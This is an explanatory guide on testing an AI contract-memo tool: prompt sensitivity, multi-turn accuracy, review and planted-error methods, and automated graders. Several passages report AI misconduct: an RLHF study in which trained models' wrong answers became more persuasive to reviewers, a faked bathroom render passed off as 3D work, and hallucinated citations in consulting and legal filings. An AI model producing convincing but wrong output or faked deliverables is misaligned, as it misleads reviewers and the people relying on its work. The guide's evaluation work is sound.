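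Newer models still have the problem, though it seems to be shrinking. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on these models. Some models lost only 10–20% in Python programming.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) tested a harder kind of conversation. The simulated user also changed details and switched between related tasks, so the study is not a direct replication. By the last message, the conversation contained everything the model needed for the final task. GPT-5.5 did worse on all four kinds of task.

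| Task | Complete request | Changing conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Search | 65% | 57% |
| Code repair | 86% | 80% |

The code-repair test has only 50 tasks, so that drop is three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one, going from 86% to 84%. The much larger loss in maths is surprising because the problems are easy. It suggests that the difficulty is keeping track of which facts still hold, which writing a renewal memo also requires.

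*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models did worse when a request was spread over several messages, even when they could search for relevant texts. One model scored 5.1 points higher than another on complete requests, but the two scored essentially the same when the request came in pieces, so a test with complete requests may not show which tool will do better in conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that frontier models also do worse when users clarify, reject or revise something partway through.

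A lower score late in a conversation can result from the grading rather than from the model's failure to follow the conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the automated grader did not receive the evidence the model had gathered earlier, so it may have marked some correct reuse of that evidence as unsupported. Anyone reviewing a memo from a long conversation therefore needs the whole conversation and every document in it.

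Even a single message can omit something important. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, in 47 combinations of model and effort setting, on data tasks from a simulated food-delivery company. One task asked where to cut couriers' bonuses. When the request also explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned an experiment in the company's records, the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0 to 74.9. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99 without the added information, so a strong model can sometimes work out what the user left out.

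In another task, the models had to count the orders that restaurants lost because their kitchens were full. None of the 47 combinations succeeded. When the researchers clarified in the request that this meant orders refused by the delivery platform, not by the restaurant, 18 succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that the original request was underspecified. A buyer who finds that a tool fails on every contract of one kind should reread the request before blaming the tool.

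More information can also make the result worse. One request asked the models to find couriers who stole orders and told them to use the company's past decisions as a guide, but those decisions had missed more than half the thieves. The average score rose from 8.8 to 32.0 when a shorter request left out that advice and the description of the scheme. At one effort setting, GPT-6 Astra caught none of the 78 thieves with the longer request and 40 with the shorter one. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each version once per setting and changed several details at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bad advice. Still, a department that tells the memo tool to follow last year's memos should first check that those memos were right.

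### Running the same request again

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a good memo on one run and a bad one on the next. Many models have a setting, called temperature, that controls this randomness. Laban and colleagues measured the gap between a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) and its bad ones (the 10th). Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction was given all at once. When the instruction came in pieces, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

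Repeated runs can separate two models that look similar on average. *BC-Bench* (2026) ran each setup five times on repairs to business software. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points in average success rate, but by 11.9 points in the share of tasks solved on all five runs. The larger gap also matters to a user who gets only one attempt and may not notice a failure.

A single success on a difficult task may be luck. In one *Argo-Bench* task, a model had to freeze payments to ten groups of fraudulent restaurants without affecting any innocent ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at its low and high effort settings but failed at the medium and highest ones. Success did not consistently rise or fall with effort, so chance probably played a part. A seller could have shown buyers either successful run without the failures.

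Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right. When Tomitsuka and colleagues asked for the number of location reports that couriers' phones had sent in January, 29 of the 47 combinations gave the same wrong number. The company's records included only some of the reports, and all 29 combinations counted only those. Similarly, a memo tool that never opens amendments could give 30 January as Northmere's notice date in all five runs.

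Repeating runs also can't replace testing more contracts. If the steady tool from the earlier example drafts memos for 20 contracts five times each, the 100 memos tell the analysts no more about its acceptance rate than one memo per contract would, and the margin of error stays at about 22 percentage points. For the erratic tool, the same 100 memos reduce the margin to about 10 points, because the result of each run is independent of the others. Most tools will fall between these extremes.

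### When the buyer's setup is too weak

The errors described so far mostly make a tool look better than it is. A buyer can also underrate a tool by giving it too little time, the wrong software or a low effort setting, and then concluding that it can't do the work.

The Remote Labor Index shows how testers can reduce this risk. After the restrictive early runs, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent at a high effort setting, with a budget chosen so that not too many projects would reach the limit. A buyer can also check how often the tool runs out of time. If this cuts off a third of the memos, the results reflect the time limit as much as the tool's ability.

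The index's second agent, which acts as a demanding client, opens the files and compares them with the brief. For a renewal memo, an agent like this could look up each clause the memo cites and ask for a correction if the clause doesn't exist. If the product includes this kind of review, the buyer should leave it on during the test. If it doesn't, the seller shouldn't quote results that depended on one.

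A limit on tool use can turn a good score into zero. Tack and colleagues let most models use a tool up to 100 times per message in their code-repair test. GPT-5.1 repaired 72% of the programs when given a complete request and none in the changing conversation, where it easily reached the limit. Two other models that often hit the limit got 200 uses per message and repaired 72% and 76%. GPT-5.1 may have searched inefficiently, which would matter in real use, but its score of zero doesn't show that it couldn't make the repairs.

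The effort setting alone can change how two models compare. On *Argo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 19.5 at low effort, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash at 18.3. At the highest setting the testers used for each, Sonnet scored 51.8 and Gemini 26.2. A buyer who ran both at low effort to save money would have thought them about equal. But higher effort costs more and takes longer, so the right setting for the test is the one the department would pay for in daily use.

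### A protocol for the memo tool

The head of procurement can guard against both errors by letting the seller prepare the tool as well as possible, then testing it with the analysts' own requests.

1. The seller tunes the tool on the 40 setup contracts, with as many prompts and settings as it likes. It then freezes the model version, prompts, effort setting and limits.
2. Five analysts who will use the tool each write a request in their own words, without seeing the seller's. They work from one short list of points to include, and a colleague checks that every request covers them.
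3. The testers run each of the 100 held-out contracts once, with one analyst's wording chosen at random. The results give the acceptance rate for ordinary use.
4. They pick ten routine contracts and ten exceptions at random from the 100 and run them with the other four wordings as well. This gives Access@5 and Reliable@5.
5. On the same 20 contracts, they run the original wording four more times, to see how much the results vary without any rewording, and the seller's wording once.

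Each run should start fresh, with no memory of earlier ones. Reviewers should not know whose wording produced a memo.

The test produces 280 memos, and a full review of them would take 140 hours at half an hour each. The analysts could instead review the first 100 in full and check the other 180 only for the critical requirements, such as the notice date. If this short check takes five minutes per memo, the total is 65 hours. A memo that passes the short check may have other faults, so the analysts should compare the prompt wordings on the critical requirements alone, across all 280 memos, and calculate the acceptance rate from the 100 full reviews.

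Faghih and colleagues suggest a cheaper benchmark design that tests half the tasks with two prompt wordings each. It estimated average success about as precisely as using one wording on every task, except on their smallest benchmark, which had 106 questions. A buyer with 100 contracts has a similarly small test set, so it should keep all the contracts and add extra wordings for only a few.

Here is one possible result for the 20 contracts, with invented numbers. The last column weights the groups by their shares of the real workload, 70% routine and 30% exceptions.

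| | Routine (10) | Exceptions (10) | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five wordings works | 10 | 7 | Access@5 = 91% |
| All five wordings work | 9 | 2 | Reliable@5 = 69% |
| Average success across wordings | 96% | 40% | 79% |

A seller free to choose among the five wordings could show a good memo for 91% of the workload. The analysts would get one about 79% of the time, and for 69% of the workload the memo would be good whoever asked. These figures are rough because each group has only ten contracts, but the analysts can still use the results to choose a fix. For the five exceptions where some wordings work and others don't, they can compare the requests and look for a phrase that helps. For the three where no wording works, they need a better tool or have to write the memo themselves.

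If the same wording also gives different results on those five contracts when the testers repeat it, the cause could be the model's randomness. Better wording may not help in that case, and a lower temperature or a second agent that checks the draft might do more. If the seller's wording does much better than the analysts' on the 20 contracts, the department can adopt it as a template after confirming the improvement on new contracts.

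If the product has a button that drafts the memo with a fixed prompt, testers should use it for the first draft and skip the different wordings. The button is a good solution to prompt sensitivity because nobody has to write a request. Testers still have to repeat the runs and test what happens when an analyst then types a question or a correction.

For that test, they can take ten contracts with amendments from a separate set and withhold each amendment until the tool has drafted its memo. The analyst then adds the amendment and asks for a revision. A reviewer checks whether the new notice date appears everywhere in the memo and whether the recommendation takes it into account. The testers also give the tool all the documents together in a new conversation. If those memos are clearly better, the analysts should start a new conversation whenever a missing document turns up.

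## Inspecting the outputs

The acceptance rate that the analysts calculate from their 100 full reviews depends on how many faults they find. Suppose 78.5% of the memos are truly acceptable, but the analysts catch only 70% of the bad ones. They will then reject 15% of the memos and report an acceptance rate of about 85%. (These numbers are invented.)

### Why outputs go unread

Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*). In McKinsey's 2025 survey report, *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents at organisations that use generative AI said that employees review everything it produces before use, while a similar share said that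 employees check 20% or less. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and some McKinsey respondents may have counted a glance as a review.

One reason is that a tool can draft hundreds of memos in a day, far more than an analyst can review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the amount of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. That fits the renewal memos, since an analyst can easily understand any one of them.

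Deadlines make checking harder, because a contract whose notice period ends tomorrow needs a decision today. Often nobody is assigned to check. The analyst passes on the draft expecting the manager to check it, and the manager approves it assuming the analyst already has. A rule that "all AI output must be reviewed" doesn't solve this unless it names the reviewer.

People also tend to trust automated systems too much, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence from aviation and monitoring work, where people overlooked problems a system failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A buyer can at least increase accountability by putting one analyst's name on each memo.

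### How confident wording hides errors

A confident tone can make a false statement harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowd workers, recruited online and paid per task, marked factual errors in the answers and could use Google or Wikipedia to check. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

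| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers reported factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more confident answers contained more errors, but the crowd workers reported fewer errors in them. The researchers weren't neutral judges, since they knew what they were testing for. The workers also had little reason to check closely, because they earned £0.60 per pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes per pair. An analyst with half an hour should do much better, but a manager who skims the Northmere memo between meetings is in much the same position as the crowd workers.

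*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to give answers that people would rate highly, usually with a program that imitates their ratings. The researchers had reviewers judge a model's answers from before and after this training. For questions about a long passage, reviewers read the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For computer programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

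| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings program built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general ratings program | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more persuasive. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because of the invented statistics in it. Wrong programs passed all the simple tests that reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

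In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The ratings program never received the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model learning to mislead. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In a version of the critique called *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose because real reviewers don't have time to check long sources.

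Given this critique, the study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the reviewers' mistakes still matter. Even before the training, reviewers who had three minutes with a long passage approved 41–47% of the wrong answers to questions about it, only slightly better than the 50% that tossing a coin would have approved.

The models in both studies are small and old. Today's models make fewer mistakes but write more fluently, and it isn't clear which change matters more to a reviewer. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reports frequent, very large errors in statistical programs that ChatGPT Codex 5.2 wrote, but leaves open whether people can spot such errors.

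The manufacturer can measure how many bad memos a quick look lets through. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers planted faults in AI-generated plans for five writing tasks. Participants judged whether the plan and draft were ready, did an exercise meant to make them think harder, and then judged them again. Similarly, the analysts could record one verdict after reading a memo for two minutes and another after a full inspection. If they pass 95 of 100 memos at first but only 80 in the end, a quick look would have let through 15 bad ones.

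### A bathroom and a ring

Images can mislead in the same way. For one Remote Labor Index project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers usually build a 3D model of the room and use software to produce the picture, or render, from it, so the picture shows a room with real dimensions.

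The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5's attractive picture came from an image generator, and that the 3D model beside it was a set of malformed, untextured shapes. A client who approved the picture would have had no usable design. A reviewer had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover the problem.

The crude prongs (the small claws that hold the stone) on the engagement ring Claude Fable 5 modeled were harder to catch. The client wanted a 3D model of the ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval, and pictures in rose and yellow gold. The reviewer had to open the right file and also know that prongs matter.

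The Northmere memo has one fault of each kind. It cites clause 14.6, and anyone who opens the contract at clause 14 can see that no such clause exists. It also doesn't mention whether the supplier can raise its prices, but a reader needs some experience of renewals to notice that omission.

Mazeika and colleagues trained their graders to look for typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images and objects that change from one file to the next. They also told graders to forgive small flaws if the professional's version had similar ones, and to stop and fail a project at the first critical flaw. Stopping early saves time when the only question is whether the work passes. A buyer who also wants to know what to repair should have reviewers read the whole memo, because otherwise the records will include only the faults that are quickest to find.

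Reviewers can also be too strict. To check for this, two of the researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where graders had wrongly preferred the professional's version. This puts the true error rate at 5.8% at most, with 95% confidence. They did this check when almost all the AI work failed, and Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer and graders to agree less often as AI work improved.

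### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte worked until June 2025, comparing the system with policy and business rules, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the final report, published on 4 July, found widespread problems with the system.

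A welfare academic told a journalist that the report contained many errors, and the journalist asked the department about them. Emails that DEWR released under freedom of information show a deputy secretary demanding an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day. On 27 August the same journalist questioned the report's citations of court cases, according to other DEWR documents. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes references to academic work that does not exist (the headline gives the price in US dollars). According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025), Deloitte admitted using generative AI, and Christopher Rudge identified the errors as hallucinations.

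On Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of the country, a corrected version appeared on the department's website. The Australian news site Region noted that more than a dozen errors had been removed. A department spokesman said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed.

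The spokesman may be right about the recommendations, because a false reference doesn't make a recommendation wrong. Deloitte could have based the recommendation on the system's own records. But a reader can't tell which recommendations depended on invented sources without redoing part of the work the department paid for.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the figure came out at a Senate hearing, where the Finance Department also admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media. DEWR separately confirmed to the trade publication CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000. In a letter dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department.

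Anyone can look up a reference in a few minutes, without special expertise. Deloitte and the department missed false references before publication that an outside reader later found.

### A law firm whose second review failed

On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that AI tools had invented case citations and misquoted legal authorities in the motion. The firm had rules against this kind of mistake and a second review to catch it, but the errors still reached the court. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, apologised to the judge on 18 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

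The firm told the court that it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" for AI, but that its staff had not followed them. The business news site PYMNTS reports that the firm's second review also missed the errors, and that opposing lawyers found them. One commentator, in *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, counted 42 errors on the three-page list that the firm sent to the judge. The firm then rechecked all its filings in the matter and found no other errors that it blamed on AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

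A database of similar legal incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, writes Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*. Some of that growth may come from people looking harder. Consulting firms have also had more trouble:

- Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes fake studies under real researchers' names in a health report for a Canadian province.
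- KPMG withdrew a report on AI after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.
- PwC published marketing reports with AI hallucinations, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026).
- Accenture faced accusations of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in a research paper, as Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports.

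In these cases, the errors that got past review were caught by an academic who knew the field, opposing lawyers who wanted to win, and UBS, which knew whether a claim about itself was true. The head of procurement can likewise give each memo to the analyst who knows that supplier best and ask for reasons to reject it. The cases can't show how often reviews fail, because errors that reviewers catch in time don't reach the newspapers.

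### An inspection procedure

The reviewers can work through the memos in seven steps:

1. Someone who won't review the memos removes names, file properties and anything else that shows whether the tool or an analyst wrote them.
2. The reviewer opens each file in the program that its recipient would use.
3. The reviewer traces every claim to a source and checks that no later document changes it.
4. The reviewer recalculates every figure and date from the original records.
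5. The reviewer compares the memo with a list, written beforehand, of what it must contain.
6. The reviewer records each fault with its type and severity, and only then accepts or rejects the memo.
7. A second person reviews a share of the memos without seeing the first person's notes.

Hiding who wrote each memo helps, because a reviewer who expects a tool to fail may check its memos more closely than a friend's. It won't work perfectly, since analysts may recognise a colleague's style.

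Opening the original file matters most for spreadsheets. A total looks the same in a PDF whether a formula produced it or someone typed it in, but in the spreadsheet program the reviewer can change an invoice amount and see whether the total changes. Hidden sheets, comments and tracked changes may also be visible only there.

A reviewer tracing the claims in the Northmere memo should start with the newest amendment and work backwards, because someone who starts with the original contract may mark the old notice period as correct and never reach the amendment.

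A figure can be genuine but still be the wrong one for the question. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on company results that contained one wrong figure. The errors were figures from an old period, year-to-date totals, another company's numbers, swapped digits and ratios with the wrong numerator. For Northmere, the reviewer should check that the €410,000 covers the past twelve months and only this supplier.

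Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the memo points to them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were omissions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but the memo won't point them to an omission either. For each test contract, an analyst should read the file and list the essential points before anyone sees the memo. For Northmere, that list would include the price increase in clause 7.4.

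Reviewers should judge an output's overall quality last, because first impressions can affect factual checks. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers to a different request. The workers marked these as less factual, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

The record for the Northmere memo could look like this:

| Fault | Type | Severity | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
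| Notice date is 30 days late | Outdated source | Critical | Read the newest amendment first |
| Clause 14.6 doesn't exist | Invented source | Critical | Open the contract at clause 14 |
| No mention of the price increase | Omission | Critical | Compare with the list of essential points |

A fault's severity should depend on what happens if nobody notices it. A wrong notice date looks fine and can be costly, so it should be rated as more severe than a misspelled supplier name, which is easy to see and harmless.

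For step 7, a second analyst could review 20 of the 100 memos. Suppose the two analysts agree on 17 of them, or 85%. If each accepted 78.5% of memos at random, they would agree 66% of the time (0.785² + 0.215²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.85 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.56.

With only 20 memos, that figure is rough, and the three disagreements are probably more useful. If one analyst missed a wrong date, the checking needs to improve. If both saw the same fault but only one thought it serious enough to reject the memo, the written standard is unclear.

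### Measuring the reviewers

Even careful reviewers miss errors, and the buyer can estimate how many by planting some. Suppose a colleague who isn't reviewing puts 20 known errors into memos for 20 extra contracts and mixes these with the 100 test memos. The reviewers catch 14 of the planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. They also find 21 errors that the tool made in the test memos. If they caught 70% of those too, the test memos contain about 21/0.70 = 30 errors, and the reviewers missed about nine.

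The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If the reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only half the natural ones, the memos contain 42 natural errors, not 30. Natural errors may well be harder to find, because a tool often writes the rest of the memo to fit its mistake. In the Northmere memo, the claim that renewal carries little risk follows from the invented clause, which makes the clause seem more plausible. A planted error may clash with the sentences around it.

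To make the planted errors more realistic, the colleague can copy faults that the tool made on the 40 setup contracts and adjust the surrounding text to fit. Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely the errors in that study resemble those in real papers. The manufacturer has an advantage because it can study the tool's real errors first.

The estimate is also imprecise with only twenty planted errors. If 14 of the 20 are caught, the 95% range for the detection rate is about 48% to 86%, so the number of natural errors could be from 25 to 44 even if the assumption holds.

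The mix of errors matters as well. In this invented example, the colleague planted five errors of each type.

| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Natural errors found | Estimated natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Invented source | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Outdated source | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Omission | 5 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 21 | 36 |

The estimated total is now 36 instead of 30, because the tool leaves things out more often than it makes other mistakes, and the reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. The detection rate for each type of error is based on only five planted errors, so the estimate of 20 omissions is little more than a guess. The buyer can still see where to improve the inspection, and could plant more omissions to get a better estimate.

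Planting one error per memo is safest, in case an obvious mistake distracts the reviewer from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested for this effect in AI reviewers that read papers with four planted errors each. Detection was 4.9 percentage points lower when another error in the paper was blatant rather than clear, but the 95% range was from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so the difference could be chance. Since every paper had four errors, the study couldn't show whether reviewers do better with only one.

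A reviewer who flags everything would have a perfect detection rate, so the buyer should also count false alarms, the correct statements that reviewers mark as wrong. An analyst who catches 18 of 20 planted errors but also rejects a quarter of the good memos will make the tool look worse than it is.

Buyers can also estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by using two reviewers. Suppose the first finds 21 natural errors in a set of memos, the second finds 20, and 14 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 14 of the second's 20, or 70%, which again suggests a total of 21/0.70 = 30. Together they found 27 different errors, so about three remain.

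This method uses only real errors, but it assumes that the reviewers miss things independently. If neither reviewer checks for price clauses, neither will list the missing ones, and the estimate will be too low. Planted omissions can reveal such shared blind spots, so both methods are worth using.

The reviewers should know that some memos contain planted errors, but not which ones. Otherwise, they may feel tricked and stop cooperating. Knowing this will probably make them more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate is likely to be higher than in ordinary work. If the system records which files reviewers open, the buyer can compare their habits during the test with their habits afterwards. For example, a reviewer who approves a memo without opening the amendment hasn't checked the notice date.

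The colleague who planted the errors must keep a list of them and remove the affected memos when the test ends. Those memos don't count towards the acceptance rate, and none should reach the manager.

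## Using automated graders without inheriting their errors

Reviewing the 280 memos from the prompt test takes the analysts 65 hours, even if they check most only for the critical requirements. An automated grader could grade them all in an afternoon and do it again each time the seller changes the tool. But its errors can be larger than the difference between a good tool and a poor one.

### How an automated grader works

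A grading program puts the request, the deliverable and an instruction into one prompt and sends it to a language model. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt may also contain a rubric or a reference, which is a correct answer written beforehand. The model replies with a label from a short list, such as yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or the better of two versions, and the program counts the labels. Slides and spreadsheets need an extra step, and *EnterpriseClawBench*, for example, turns them into page images.

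Automated graders are attractive mainly because they cost less than human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts grading a GDPval task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average. A seller who wants to compare 50 versions of a prompt can't afford that much expert time, and neither can a buyer who wants to check every memo.

A grader can only catch faults that its prompt equips it to detect. A grader that lacks the amendment to the Northmere contract will probably pass the wrong notice date. If the prompt contains the right date, the grader only has to compare two dates.

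### A grader that was right until the models improved

The Remote Labor Index became more expensive to score as models improved, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the grading with an agent built from a leading model. The agent opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The testers tuned this grader on work from four earlier models (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). People had accepted 3.3% of this work, so the testers adjusted a single threshold until the grader accepted about the same share. They then used the grader, unchanged, on work from two newer models.

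| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the grader | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Over 240 projects, that would mean counting 43 successes for GPT-5.5 instead of 15. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the error.

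The grader still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a grader is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work a model can do. Ranking these models was also fairly easy, because people had accepted about twice as much work from the new ones as from the old ones. A buyer choosing between two similar tools needs a comparison that can detect smaller differences.

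The explanation offered is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. A grader has to open a project in professional software, use the software competently and notice what a client would notice. Today's agents are weak at all of this. For example, a grader that can't reliably use 3D software will miss GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture.

This explains why the grader misses faults, but not why it missed more of them in newer models. Plausibly, the older models often failed in obvious ways, with empty files or childish drawings, while the newer models' faults are harder to see. The tuning may also have hidden errors from the start, because it matched the overall acceptance rate, and a grader can accept 3% of the projects without accepting the right ones.

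### Agreement with experts on office work

GDPval's tasks are more like the renewal memo, and its automated grader does better. Patwardhan and colleagues gave full credit when the grader and an expert reached the same verdict on a pair of deliverables, half credit when only one of them called a tie, and none when they preferred different deliverables. The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

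Even a gap of five points can matter, because agreement rates don't show the direction of the errors. If some experts are strict and others lenient, their differences partly cancel out over many tasks, but a single grader that overrates long memos makes the same error every time. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader often couldn't grade them, for example when a task required internet access, a programming language other than Python or the ability to assess music by ear.

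File format also affects how reliable a grader is. *EnterpriseClawBench* reports inflated scores for spreadsheets and presentations compared with text, but its check against human raters complicates that finding. On 24 text deliverables, the grader's average score was close to the human average (0.504 against 0.476), and the rank correlation was 0.79. On 24 visual deliverables, the grader scored much lower than people did (0.492 against 0.666), and the correlation was −0.26. The visual group also includes web pages and images, so the grader may overrate spreadsheets and still be too harsh on the group as a whole. With so few items, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the grader ranks visual work as people do.

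The graders Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far better on visual work, with a correlation of 0.87. If a seller cites a second model's agreement as confirmation, it may therefore show only that both models make the same mistakes.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

A grader is a language model with a prompt, so its judgments can change with the prompt's wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 graders on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each grader was given two wordings of the instruction, twice each, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between different wordings, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

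| What the grader decides | Extra disagreement after rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5? | 18.1 points |
| Is this statement correct, yes or no? | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better? | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant? | 3.4 points |

Much of the instability in the coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale. Most changes were of a single step, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the effects for coherence and factual correctness were clearly larger than two points, their threshold for practical importance. They tested no OpenAI models. The most stable grader with complete results was Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model.

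Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models five wordings of each grading instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 when they repeated the same prompt, but across wordings it averaged 0.40 or lower, depending on how they combined the results. Ten human annotators who also saw different wordings reached 0.80, so the instructions were probably clear enough. The graders were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but a small test with GPT-5.1 suggested that the problem persists.

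Rewording a grader's prompt can change individual verdicts a lot while leaving the overall results much the same. In three datasets with human ratings, the usual prompt and the best of the five differed by at most 0.02 in how well their scores correlated with those ratings. An average over hundreds of memos may therefore change little if the prompt is reworded, but a single verdict is a poor reason to send a memo to the manager unread.

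Using several wordings helps. Subasic and colleagues got the closest match to human ratings by keeping a verdict only when more than half of the five wordings produced it. Part of that gain probably comes from dropping hard cases, because on tasks with more than two possible labels there was a majority only 59% of the time. A buyer can send the memos without a majority to an analyst.

The order in which a grader sees two versions can also affect the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier edition of their benchmark partly because the correct version always came first, so a grader that always answered "A" looked perfect. Anyone who uses a grader to compare two tools' memos should run each pair in both orders.

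### Do models favour their own output?

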